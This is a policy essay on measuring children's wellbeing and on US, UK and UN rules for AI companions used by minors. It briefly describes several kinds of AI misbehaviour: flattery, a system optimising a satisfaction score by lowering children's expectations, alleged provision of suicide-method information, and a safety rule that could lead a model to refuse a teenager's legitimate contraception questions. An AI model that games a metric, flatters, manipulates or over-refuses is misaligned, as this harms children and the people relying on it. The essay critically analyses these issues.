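A questionnaire works only if the people who answer it understand the questions as intended. *Children's Best Interests in Digital Policy and Practice* (Baghdasaryan and Vosloo, 2026) reports 17 UNICEF consultations with 209 children aged 10 to 17 in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Sierra Leone, Spain, Uganda and the United States. Facilitators began with a story about a playground to explain the best interests of the child, the principle at the centre of the Convention. When the children then discussed what was and wasn't in their best interests online, many of them took the phrase to mean whatever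 they found interesting or enjoyable. A child in Malaysia named Roblox, an online games platform, "because it's fun".

Some of the older children knew that apps can work against them. A teenager in Brazil compared TikTok to a shopping mall, where you go in and lose track of time, and many participants said that companies design platforms to do this. Yet they often still described the same platforms as good for them, and some blamed themselves for using them too much. If a survey asked these teenagers whether an app served their interests, they could therefore say yes even after describing how they lose control of their use.

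Baghdasaryan and Vosloo do not say how many children understood the phrase this way, and they warn that the results don't represent children in general. UNICEF's offices and partners chose participants for diversity. The team piloted the method only in Italy, in English, and translated the discussions from several languages. Younger children struggled with the principle even after the explanation, and some grew tired during sessions of about six hours. Google funded the work, although the recommendations include stronger regulation of technology companies.

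Nobody asked adults the same question, and they might well make the same mistake, since "interests" has both meanings in English. The consultations are therefore better evidence about the phrase than about the children's judgement. When discussing particular features, the same children weighed privacy against safety and linked some uses of technology to anxiety and low self-esteem. A developer would learn more by asking a child whether an app makes it hard to get to sleep than whether it is in her best interests.

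### How reliably children answer

Children can answer simple questions about their own lives earlier than many adults expect. *How young can children reliably and validly self-report* (Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle, 2007) analysed answers from 8,591 children aged 5 to 16, most from a Californian health insurance programme and the rest from clinics and hospitals. The children completed the PedsQL, a 23-item questionnaire about problems with health, feelings, other children and school over the past month. Those aged 5 to 7 chose between three faces, from happy to sad, and older children used a five-point scale.

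The first three columns of figures in the table give Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as a person's answers to related questions become more consistent. The last three show how closely children's scores agreed with their parents' scores for them, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything up to 0.40 is poor to fair.

| Age | Reliability: whole questionnaire | Reliability: feelings | Reliability: other children | Agreement with parent: whole questionnaire | Agreement: feelings | Agreement: other children |
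|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Varni and colleagues conclude that children as young as 5 can report reliably on their health-related quality of life. They use the customary reliability thresholds of 0.70 for comparing groups and 0.90 for interpreting one person's score. Even 6-year-olds' answers about feelings are just reliable enough to compare groups of children, but no age group's answers about feelings or friends are reliable enough to monitor an individual child.

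The standard error of one child's score is SD × √(1 − α), where SD is the standard deviation, or typical spread of scores, and α is the reliability. Among healthy 6-year-olds, the feelings scale runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of about 18.5 and a reliability of 0.70, so the standard error is 18.5 × √0.30, or about 10 points. When a researcher compares two scores from the same child, both contain error, so they must differ by about 28 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At age 15, they must still differ by about 22 points. A companion that treated a 10-point rise in one child's score as an improvement would mostly be responding to noise, although an average rise of 10 points across thousands of children would mean a great deal.

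Alpha also does not detect some invalid answers, because a child who thinks every question is about today, or who picks the same face every time, answers very consistently. Varni and colleagues therefore checked whether healthy children scored higher than chronically ill ones, and found that they did at every age. But on the feelings scale the gap was only 3 points at age 6, compared with 9 at age 16. Nearly half of the healthy 14-year-olds also had the best possible score for getting on with other children, so that scale could not have registered any improvement in their friendships.

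Other studies have had less success with young children. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment*, a Dutch study of 5- to 7-year-olds, notes that translated versions of the PedsQL have often been less reliable at these ages, and that most questionnaires start at 8. In the Chinese study of 9- to 12-year-olds, the life satisfaction scale had a reliability of only 0.68. Varni owns the copyright in the PedsQL and earns money from it, so he has an interest in the favourable conclusion. However, he published figures detailed enough for others to dispute it.

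### Parents as stand-ins

In a proxy report, a parent or teacher answers on the child's behalf. Parents can notice a limp more easily than loneliness. A review by Eiser and Morse, cited by Varni and colleagues, found correlations above 0.50 between parents' and children's answers about physical activity, but below 0.30 for feelings and social life. At 0.30, one set of answers accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. A developer might still be tempted to use proxy reports for young children, or trust them more than the answers of a teenager who loves the product.

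The PedsQL data don't follow this pattern, since parents and young children agreed more about feelings than about physical health. One possible reason is that the families in the insurance programme answered by post, and parents helped their 5- to 7-year-olds after filling in their own form. Help can't explain everything, because parents who dictated the answers would have produced high agreement on every scale. It may explain part of the difference from *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports*, which gave the same questionnaire to 103 children aged 5½ to 8½ and their parents. Agreement on the total score there was 0.09, close to none. The Dutch study, *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment*, also links agreement to whether a parent is present.

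Parents sometimes overrate their children's wellbeing and sometimes underrate it. The parents of the 103 children rated their children's lives better than the children did. The review *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* reports that parents of children with cancer tend to report more difficulty than the children do, especially with feelings. It suggests that the parents' own distress may be a cause. A developer therefore can't correct parents' answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

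Agreement between a parent's report and a child's doesn't prove that either is accurate. A mother and son may both say that he is fine because neither has noticed how rarely he sees anyone. Disagreement can be more useful. If a 12-year-old reports that she is lonely and her father reports that she has plenty of friends, averaging their scores would hide the most important fact, that he doesn't know she is lonely. Parents' reports on the use of an AI companion have a further gap, because the conversations that matter most may take place after the parents have gone to bed.

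### A score that rises while friendships shrink

In this invented example, Nadia, who is 12, starts using an AI companion in January. A researcher asks her then, and again in July, to rate how satisfied she is with her friends from 0 to 10. For simplicity, assume that her rating is ten times the hours she spends with friends each week, divided by the hours she would consider enough, up to a maximum of 10.

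| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week with friends | 9 | 4 |
| Hours she would consider enough | 15 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with her friends | 6 | 8 |

Nadia is answering honestly and remembers correctly. She spends less than half as much time with friends as before, but the amount she considers enough has fallen even further, perhaps because the companion fills her evenings. Health researchers call this change in standards response shift, and they see it in patients who report a good quality of life after an illness has taken away things they once thought essential.

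Suppose the developer is also testing a second companion, which keeps suggesting that children ring a friend. After six months with it, Nadia would be spending 10 hours a week with friends, still want 15, and give a satisfaction rating of 6.7. A system tuned to raise the satisfaction score would choose the first companion, then learn to do more of whatever made children content with less. Lowering a child's expectations raises the score just as well as improving her friendships, and may be much easier for software that talks to her every day.

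Nadia could also have changed what she means by "friends". If she counts the companion as a friend by July, her rating goes up even if her standard stays the same. A researcher can largely prevent this by asking about "children you know in person".

Detecting a changed standard takes more work. In July the researcher could ask Nadia to rate January again. By her new standard, 9 hours would have been more than enough, so she would give January a 10, and her July rating of 8 would show a decline. But this depends on her remembering January accurately, which is hard even for adults. Records of how she spends her time, or a teacher's account of whom she sits with at lunch, don't depend on her standard.

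These measures can also suggest a problem where there is none. Nadia may have swapped a crowd she didn't much like for one close friend, in which case the fall in hours and the rise in satisfaction would both be accurate. A researcher who saw the two measures diverge would have to find out why before calling the change good or bad.

### A trial with adults

Something similar may have happened in the best-known experiment on the effects of chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other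 people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised slightly less. A developer who measured only loneliness would have reported a success. However, every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that chatbots caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might have caused them.

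People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness could have caused heavy use instead of resulting from it. They did randomly assign conversation topics, which gives firmer evidence about the effects of those topics. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up a little lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Whether they were better off overall depends on which outcome matters more, and that may differ between a child and a 45-year-old.

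Several facts about the participants weigh against applying these results to minors. Their average age was 40, and more than half were married or in a relationship. They averaged about 5 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged 28, less than half of Ruth's hour every evening. Nearly three-quarters had never used a companion app.

The study included no children, so extending its findings to them is risky. In an exploratory analysis, older participants were more likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Extending that trend down to age 13 would imply that children are the safest users, with no data from children to support it. The four-week experiment on relational replies that Neugnot-Cerioli describes has the same limitation because it also used adults. These trials can suggest what to measure in minors, such as loneliness together with time spent with people,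 but not what results to expect.

### Adult measures fail adults too

None of these measures works perfectly even for adults. The Cantril ladder is one of the most widely used questions about wellbeing, and survey teams ask it every year in more than 140 countries. Yet Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, analysed the words of 1,581 British adults and found that the question leads them to think about money and status. Adults also get used to bad circumstances, misread questions and give top ratings to chatbots that flatter them. If researchers accept these faults in adults, the same faults may not be enough reason to reject the measures for children.

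Some faults of these measures are probably no worse in children. A bad mood on the day of the survey distorts anyone's answers. A 13-year-old can say whether she felt cheerful this week about as well as an adult can. The ladder's association with wealth might even be weaker in children who have never had to pay bills.

Shifting personal standards are a bigger problem when measuring children's wellbeing, because the companion being evaluated may help form those standards. A companion can also change what an adult expects of her friends, but she has decades of other friendships to compare it with. Mistakes about children also do more harm. If a misleading score hides two years of loneliness, a woman in her forties loses those two years, but a girl who is lonely from 11 to 13 may also miss much of the practice that later friendships depend on.

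The OECD argues that measures for children, more than measures for adults, have to cover home, school and neighbourhood, because children's wellbeing depends so heavily on those surroundings. A child's score can fall because her parents are separating or her teacher left, and she can do little about either. Without a comparison group of similar children, a developer could easily mistake the effects of events at home or school for effects of the companion.

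### Measures made for children

Researchers who recognised these problems have written questionnaires for children. One of these, KIDSCREEN, is for ages 8 to 18 and comes in several lengths. The 10-item version asks about low mood, concentration, energy, school, and relations with friends and family, according to *The Spanish Version of the Unified Protocol for Transdiagnostic Treatment*, a plan for a school programme that uses it. The 27-item version gives five separate scores, for physical wellbeing, psychological wellbeing, autonomy and relations with parents, friends and social support, and school. Separate scores are useful to a developer because a companion could improve a child's mood while weakening her friendships, and a single total might not change.

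KIDSCREEN measures wellbeing mainly as health and omits much that children value, including play for its own sake. Its scores may also fall as children grow up. In *Health-related Quality of Life in Children and Adolescents After Successful Treatment*, a study of young people a year after treatment for hepatitis C, older patients had lower psychological wellbeing scores, though the correlation of −0.35 had a wide margin of error. A developer who followed the same users from age 11 to 14 might therefore see a decline in scores unrelated to the companion.

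Children's Worlds, an international survey, went further by letting children help write the questions. According to *The Structure of Children's Subjective Well-being*, children proposed three of the six items on its general scale during earlier research. The *Kairos study protocol* reproduces the items, which are much plainer than Diener's and include "I enjoy my life" and "I like my life". Children don't have to compare their lives with an ideal or imagine living them over. A second scale covers particular areas of life, including the people the child lives with, her friends and her life as a student.

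But plain wording doesn't solve the problem of the moving standard. Nadia's rising satisfaction with her friends would look just as good on the Children's Worlds scale. Another problem is that children aged 8 and 9 choose from five options or five faces, while older children use a scale from 0 to 10, so a child's scores at 9 and 11 aren't directly comparable.

Neither questionnaire was written with a companion in mind, and children's measures in general omit some of what a companion affects. *Concepts and measures of children's well-being* (Hall and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on children with experience of foster or residential care and found that it seldom covered identity, inclusion, safety, support or trust, although children in care had named these as central to their wellbeing. A companion most readily imitates trust and support, so a developer would need to ask whom a child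 trusts and what that person has actually done for her.

UNICEF's RITEC project (Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children) applies most directly to AI companions. UNICEF developed it with the LEGO Group and academic partners to help designers of digital games. It lists eight aspects of wellbeing that play can support: autonomy, competence, emotions, relationships, creativity, identities, safety, and diversity and inclusion. A team designing a storytelling companion could use the list to ask, for instance, whether the child or the software invents the plot.

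RITEC is mainly a guide to design, so a developer can't use it to tell how a particular child's life is going. It also needs to be applied carefully to companions, because its criterion for relationships can be met in a different way than in games. A multiplayer game supports relationships by bringing children together, but a companion can appear to meet the criterion by giving the child a relationship with the companion itself.

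Raghavan and Alexandrova think that measurement needs a theory of children's wellbeing, because a list of questions doesn't show which answers matter most. Their theory has two conditions. First, the child must develop abilities suited to her stage that will, as far as anyone knows, equip her for a successful future in her surroundings. Second, she must engage with the world now as children do, for instance with curiosity, spontaneity and emotional security. Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other.

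That last requirement affects how a child's welfare should be scored. Suppose, with invented figures, that one boy scores 9 out of 10 for abilities and 3 for curiosity and security, and another scores 6 for each. Their averages are equal, but if one condition can't compensate for the other, the first boy is doing worse. A developer who adopted the theory should therefore report the two scores separately or look at the lower one. An average could reward a companion that improved a child's abilities by turning every game into a lesson, even if the child became less curious and secure.

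Raghavan and Alexandrova also conclude that children's own answers need objective measures beside them, such as health, belonging, bullying and progress at school, at least until the children are older. They want measures that vary with developmental stage and don't assume a disabled child is doing badly. Their theory has gaps. The second condition relies on an idea of normal childhood that psychologists have yet to turn into a test, and they decline to say what a successful future is. They suggest basing measurement on whatever a community broadly agrees about how adults should function. A town or a school might be able to do this, but a companion with users in fifty countries doesn't serve a single community.

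## What laws and companies already require for minors

Developers have to follow rules about children's welfare even though they have no agreed way to measure it. American states have written many of the newest rules, often in response to deaths. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. In January 2026 Character.AI settled several, including those brought by the families of Sewell Setzer and of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13. The settlements did not establish whether the product caused either death.

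The rules barely define a child's welfare, but what they forbid or require implies some idea of it. Some exclude minors altogether, others list behaviour that a companion must avoid, and a few require a company to assess how its product affects children and act on the findings.

### Keeping minors out

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It had not become law by September, when NPR reported that no federal law governed AI systems.

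The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would make companies freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Typing a birth date would not be enough, and each violation could cost up to $250,000. A chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two conditions. Either it persistently shows affection or engages with the user's "emotional disclosures", or it keeps a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

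Character.AI's characters clearly fit this definition, but general chatbots are harder to classify. A homework chatbot might count as a companion if a 15-year-old tells it night after night about her parents' divorce and it responds with sympathy. Its developer could avoid the ban by training it to change the subject whenever a teenager confides in it, but that would do little to help her.

A ban makes sense if companions offer minors nothing that could outweigh the risk, or if nobody can yet tell which minors would benefit. The second reason is easier to defend, and it spares the developer from measuring welfare. But a ban doesn't help the child it excludes, who may have turned to a companion because she had nobody else. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification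 and blanket bans failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. He prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Civil liberties and privacy groups also object to the GUARD Act's broad wording, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

California came close to banning AI companions for children in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Users can get most language models to do at least one of these, so few companies could have been sure their products complied.

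Character.AI voluntarily ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. The change took effect faster than any statute, but the company can reverse it.

### Lists of forbidden behaviour

California enacted a milder law, SB 243, in the same year as the veto. It requires companies to have a protocol for responding to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, then remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, according to the text published by the California Legislature. It must also prevent sexually explicit material, according to the summary of the law in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

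SB 243 mainly aims to give children accurate information and protect them from the worst content. Ruth, the 12-year-old who talks to her companion for an hour every evening, would never see its three-hour reminder, and some children feel guilty about leaving a companion even when they know it is software. NPR reports that consumer advocates consider SB 243 friendly to industry, and that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow it.

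New York's list is much longer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) names twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. Among other things, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions, or that it has a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user;
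- present anything as its own opinion, make emotional appeals, or flatter the user;
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or use health or personal information from an earlier session;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults;
- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or produce sexually explicit content;
- pursue engagement at the expense of its safety guardrails.

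The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so it applies to ChatGPT even when a pupil uses it only for homework. Customer-service, research and technical tools are exempt if they can't discuss anything else.

The law's restrictions protect a "covered minor", a user whom the company actually knows to be under 18. Not knowing a user's age doesn't exempt a company, because it may provide the banned features only if it has also used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. An adult who skips the check therefore gets the version for minors. Companies may accept a user's own word only when the user claims to be under 18. They must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information afterwards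 unless another law requires them to keep it.

Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill, called it the strongest of its kind in the country, according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*. Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained of "vague language", and the complaint has some merit. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 12-year-old shows a chatbot her poem, the reply "I love the last line" is probably illegal. "The last line works well" might be honest feedback or flattery, and the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious developer would make the chatbot colder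 than the law requires.

New York's list seems to be based on the idea that children need relationships with people, and that a convincing imitation harms them or puts them at too much risk. An earlier New York law, which has applied to users of all ages since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by its memory of past sessions and its unprompted emotional questions, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. The new law forbids companies to give minors either feature, so a teenager in New York can still have a chatbot, but not one that meets the state's own definition of a companion. The Business Council of New York State claimed that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That is an exaggeration, since a chatbot that explains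 fractions without claiming to be a teacher or a friend remains legal.

### Duties to look after the child

California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used. OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

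The list of forbidden behaviour in Adam's Law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is often more precise than New York's. It includes praise that is "disproportionate to the context", simulated romantic interest, and purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going. Companies must take "reasonable measures" against these, so a single bad reply is not automatically a violation.

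Before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion, the law also requires it to assess the risks to children, explain how it tested for them and take steps to reduce them. By 2028 it must test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features, and repeat the test every two years. By default, a child may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the companion may not send push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

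If a company judges that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. It can notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must then tell the child that it has done so.

These duties resemble the impact assessment that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends, but California's law requires developers to look only for harm. It lists physical or financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy, unlawful discrimination, and severe, foreseeable psychological harm "to a reasonable child". A developer might find none of these even if its companion slowly took the place of a girl's friends. The phrase "reasonable child" also focuses the assessment on how an ordinary child would react, although the heaviest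 users may be lonelier and more anxious than most.

Congress is divided over a similar duty for online platforms in general. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent listed harms, such as compulsive use and suicidal behaviour. The House passed a version without that duty, and Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the Senate's version quickly, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. Paul argues that a duty of care would push companies to remove lawful material for fear of lawsuits. Senator Edward Markey, who voted for the bill in committee, worries that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. The same could happen with companions if a developer decided it was safest not to answer a girl's questions about bisexuality.

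The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which the data protection regulator issued in 2020, comes closer to the Convention. Its first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in designing any online service that children are likely to use. Because it is a data protection code, it applies more directly to what a companion stores about a child than to what the companion tells the child. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act also refer to children's rights and age-appropriate design. The act's platform rules focus on services that spread users' content to the public, so the guidelines fit a chatbot inside a social network better than a stand-alone companion.

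In its guidance on AI and children, revised in December 2025, UNICEF asks companies to support children's best interests, development and wellbeing. This is broader than any of the American laws because it covers a product's benefits to a child as well as the harm it avoids. But UNICEF can't fine companies, and it leaves them to decide what supporting a child's development means for a particular product.

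### What companies promise

Companies' own policies follow the same three patterns. Anthropic's consumer terms have excluded minors by requiring users of Claude to be at least 18. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters but not to its general assistant. In 2025 Google began to offer its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through parent-supervised accounts, which gives parents much of the responsibility.

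In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as young children nor as adults, and be open about what they can expect from it. Treating teenagers as a group between children and adults is close to the idea of evolving capacities. Putting safety first is harder to reconcile with the Convention, under which no right ranks above another. The safety rule is a good one when a teenager mentions an overdose, but it could lead a model to refuse a 17-year-old's questions about contraception.

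When a company publishes a principle, outsiders can compare what it intends with what its product does, but without access to the company's records they see only their own test conversations. Adam's Law will help, because it requires companies to undergo independent child safety audits. The public will learn less from the audits than the state does, since reports submitted to the attorney general are confidential. According to GovBuddy, the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits starting in 2028.

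Companies also influence the laws meant to regulate them. NPR found that the technology industry had heavy input in drafting many state bills, and that some bills already enacted will exempt most of the popular chatbots because of how they are worded. Concern for teenagers' welfare doesn't easily explain an exemption for the products they use most. Still, industry knowledge can make a rule more workable, and a company's support for a bill doesn't prove that the bill is weak.

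### Rules for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old

Most of the American rules treat everyone under 18 alike. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill introduced in April 2026, is an exception because its parental controls vary by age (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*).

| Rule | Status | Differences by age among minors |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bill, sent to the full Senate in May 2026 | None |
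| CHATBOT Act | Bill, introduced in April 2026 | Parental controls in age tiers |
| New York's law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
| SB 243 | Enacted in 2025; Adam's Law replaces its duties to known minors | None |
| Adam's Law | Most duties begin on 1 July 2027 | Looser memory rules from 16; parents must be able to block access for those under 16 |
| UK design code | Issued in 2020 | Guidance for five age bands, from under 6 to 16–17 |

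Another California law, SB 867, places a four-year ban on making and selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

A single limit at 18 is simple to apply but has odd results. In New York, a chatbot may not give a user its opinion of her poem the day before she turns 18, but it may act as her boyfriend the day after her birthday, once the company has checked her age. The UK code and Adam's Law fit the evidence on development better, though California's line at 16 still groups 15-year-olds with 6-year-olds.

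Adam's Law also reduces the need for age checks. A company can rely on an age-bracket signal from the user's device or app store. Or it can give every user the main protections for children, so it doesn't need to know anyone's age. Adults would then have to show that they are adults before changing the default settings.

### Memory, and the child who is getting worse

New York and California differ most over what a companion may remember. In New York, a chatbot talking to a minor may not use information about the user's health, wellbeing or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. It also may not ask about the user's emotions except in direct response to something the user wrote. The law makes no exception for safety, or for a child or parent who wants the companion to remember.

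These bans protect children from a form of manipulation. If a companion knows that a boy's father has left home, it can open the next evening's chat by asking how the boy is coping, and he may stay for an hour when he should be asleep. As it remembers more, it seems to know him better and becomes harder to leave. Supporters had this in mind. Common Sense Media's fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists user data, along with personification and emotional engagement, as a means of simulating companionship. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The clause in the statute is narrower, because it restricts using the information in a conversation and doesn't mention storing it.

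The bans also prevent a companion from detecting that a child is getting worse. Suppose Maya, who is 14, mentions on Monday that she can't sleep. On Thursday she writes that she has stopped having lunch with her friends. The following Tuesday she asks for help with an essay and adds that it doesn't really matter whether she hands it in. Each remark is ordinary, but an aunt who heard all three would probably ask what was wrong. In New York, a chatbot could respond to the remark about the essay, but it couldn't connect it with the sleep or the lunches, or ask how she had been since Thursday.

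Some invented figures illustrate why it helps to consider the three remarks together. Suppose that about 1 child in 100 is becoming seriously depressed, and that each remark is three times as common among those children as among others. One remark raises the chance that Maya is one of them from about 1% to 3%, which is too little to act on. If the remarks were independent, all three would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance to about 21%. That is enough to justify a gentle question, although about four out of five such children would not be seriously depressed. In reality the remarks would overlap, since a child who sleeps badly for any reason may also lose interest in essays, so the true figure would be lower than 21% but still higher than the 3% from a single remark.

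The lawsuits give some reason to doubt that companies would use such knowledge well. Nhando reports that the Raines' complaint alleges OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If the complaint is right, OpenAI did too little with the information it had. That would support New York's distrust of companies that collect children's confidences, but it is a stronger reason to require companies to act on what they learn than to forbid them from storing it.

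New York's earlier law requires companies to find ways to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025), and the new law leaves that duty in place. A company might argue that it needs to look across sessions to fulfil the duty. It might also argue that software that reads stored chats overnight isn't using them during an interaction. Both arguments are untested, and the size of the penalties will discourage companies from trying them. The state's attorney general can issue rules under the law and could clarify the point, though a court might not accept a rule that created an exception the legislature left out.

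The business groups mostly criticize the law as broad and vague. "Matters personal to the user" could indeed cover almost anything. Ruth's companion could probably continue their detective story from the night before, but might not be allowed to ask whether her spelling test went well. A 17-year-old with diabetes would have to explain his condition again every day.

California also requires companies to keep memory across conversations off by default, but its definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so a company could still connect Maya's three remarks. Parents with linked accounts can turn memory on. Users aged 16 and over may return to stored conversations as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The company may also turn full memory on by default for these users if it has effective controls, such as ones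 that stop the companion from bringing up topics again that the company considers risky.

California's approach is better for Maya and gives most other children nearly the same protection as New York's. But a company could keep almost everything a child writes by claiming it is necessary for safety, so the protection depends heavily on whether auditors challenge such claims. The law also lets a company check whether Maya is getting worse but doesn't clearly require it to. The company must alert a parent or connect her to a crisis line only if it finds a credible and imminent threat, and nothing she has written so far comes close to that.

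## Turning best interests into a design target

These laws specify much of what a companion must not do to Maya, but very little of what it should do for her. Oxford CCAI's *Commentary published at IEEE* describes the same gap in AI policy generally, where new laws set broad goals for children but often give designers little practical guidance. A design target fills the gap by stating what a companion should achieve and avoid, specifically enough to guide its training, features and tests.

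### A process to start from

5Rights' *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) gives developers a process for finding and reducing risks to children, from the first statement of a system's purpose to its retirement. Under its nine criteria, a system should be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, offer redress, and uphold children's rights. The code covers any AI system that affects children, including one that only decides when to send notifications.

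Several of the code's provisions would be demanding for companion developers. Precautions depend on the risk to children, so a start-up must provide the same protections as a large firm whose product poses the same risk. A company that can't meet the code must narrow its product until it no longer affects children, or not build it. Parental controls don't make up for careless design. 5Rights warns against assuming that the youngest children are always in the most danger, since a 15-year-old uses more services with less supervision.

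A team could follow much of this process and still not know how to answer a 10-year-old who wants to chat at midnight. The code is also voluntary, and the head of international affairs at 5Rights, which published it, says in *UNCRC turns 35* that voluntary measures "have failed". At the launch, 5Rights asked regulators to put the code into enforceable standards (*Reclaiming AI for the next generation*, 2025). Until they do, the code will mainly help companies that already want to be careful.

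### Building the target

A developer would begin with hard constraints, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh. They come from rights that settle a matter without any weighing:

- Safety: the companion does not help a child plan self-harm, take part in sexual role-play with a child or act as a child's romantic partner.
- Privacy: the company does not use a child's confidences for advertising or to lengthen conversations, and passes them on only when someone is in serious danger.
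- Honesty: the companion does not claim to be human, to have feelings, or to keep secrets that other people can read.
- Exploitation: the companion does not plead with a child to stay, or sell anything as a way to keep the relationship going.

All of these forbid acts. A developer can obey many prohibitions at once, but duties to achieve results eventually conflict. For example, a duty to keep every child safe can conflict with a duty to keep every child's secrets. The exception for danger is meant to prevent that conflict. Prohibitions also fit the Committee's refusal to rank rights, because they limit what a company may do but don't rank safety above other rights, such as access to information.

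A companion could respect every constraint and still be useless, so the design target also needs aims based on the developmental needs the companion affects. Each aim should describe a change in the child's life, such as sleeping enough, making up with a friend after a quarrel, or starting an essay unaided. "Supportive conversations" would be a poor aim because a companion could have them every night with a child who spoke to nobody else. The aims should also include goods of childhood, such as spending an evening inventing a dragon.

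The child's wish then counts for more the more capable the child is of making that kind of decision. It counts for less as the stakes grow, and as granting the wish becomes harder to undo than refusing it. Reversibility can matter more than the stakes, as it does for the 16-year-old who doesn't want her parents to know that she may be bisexual.

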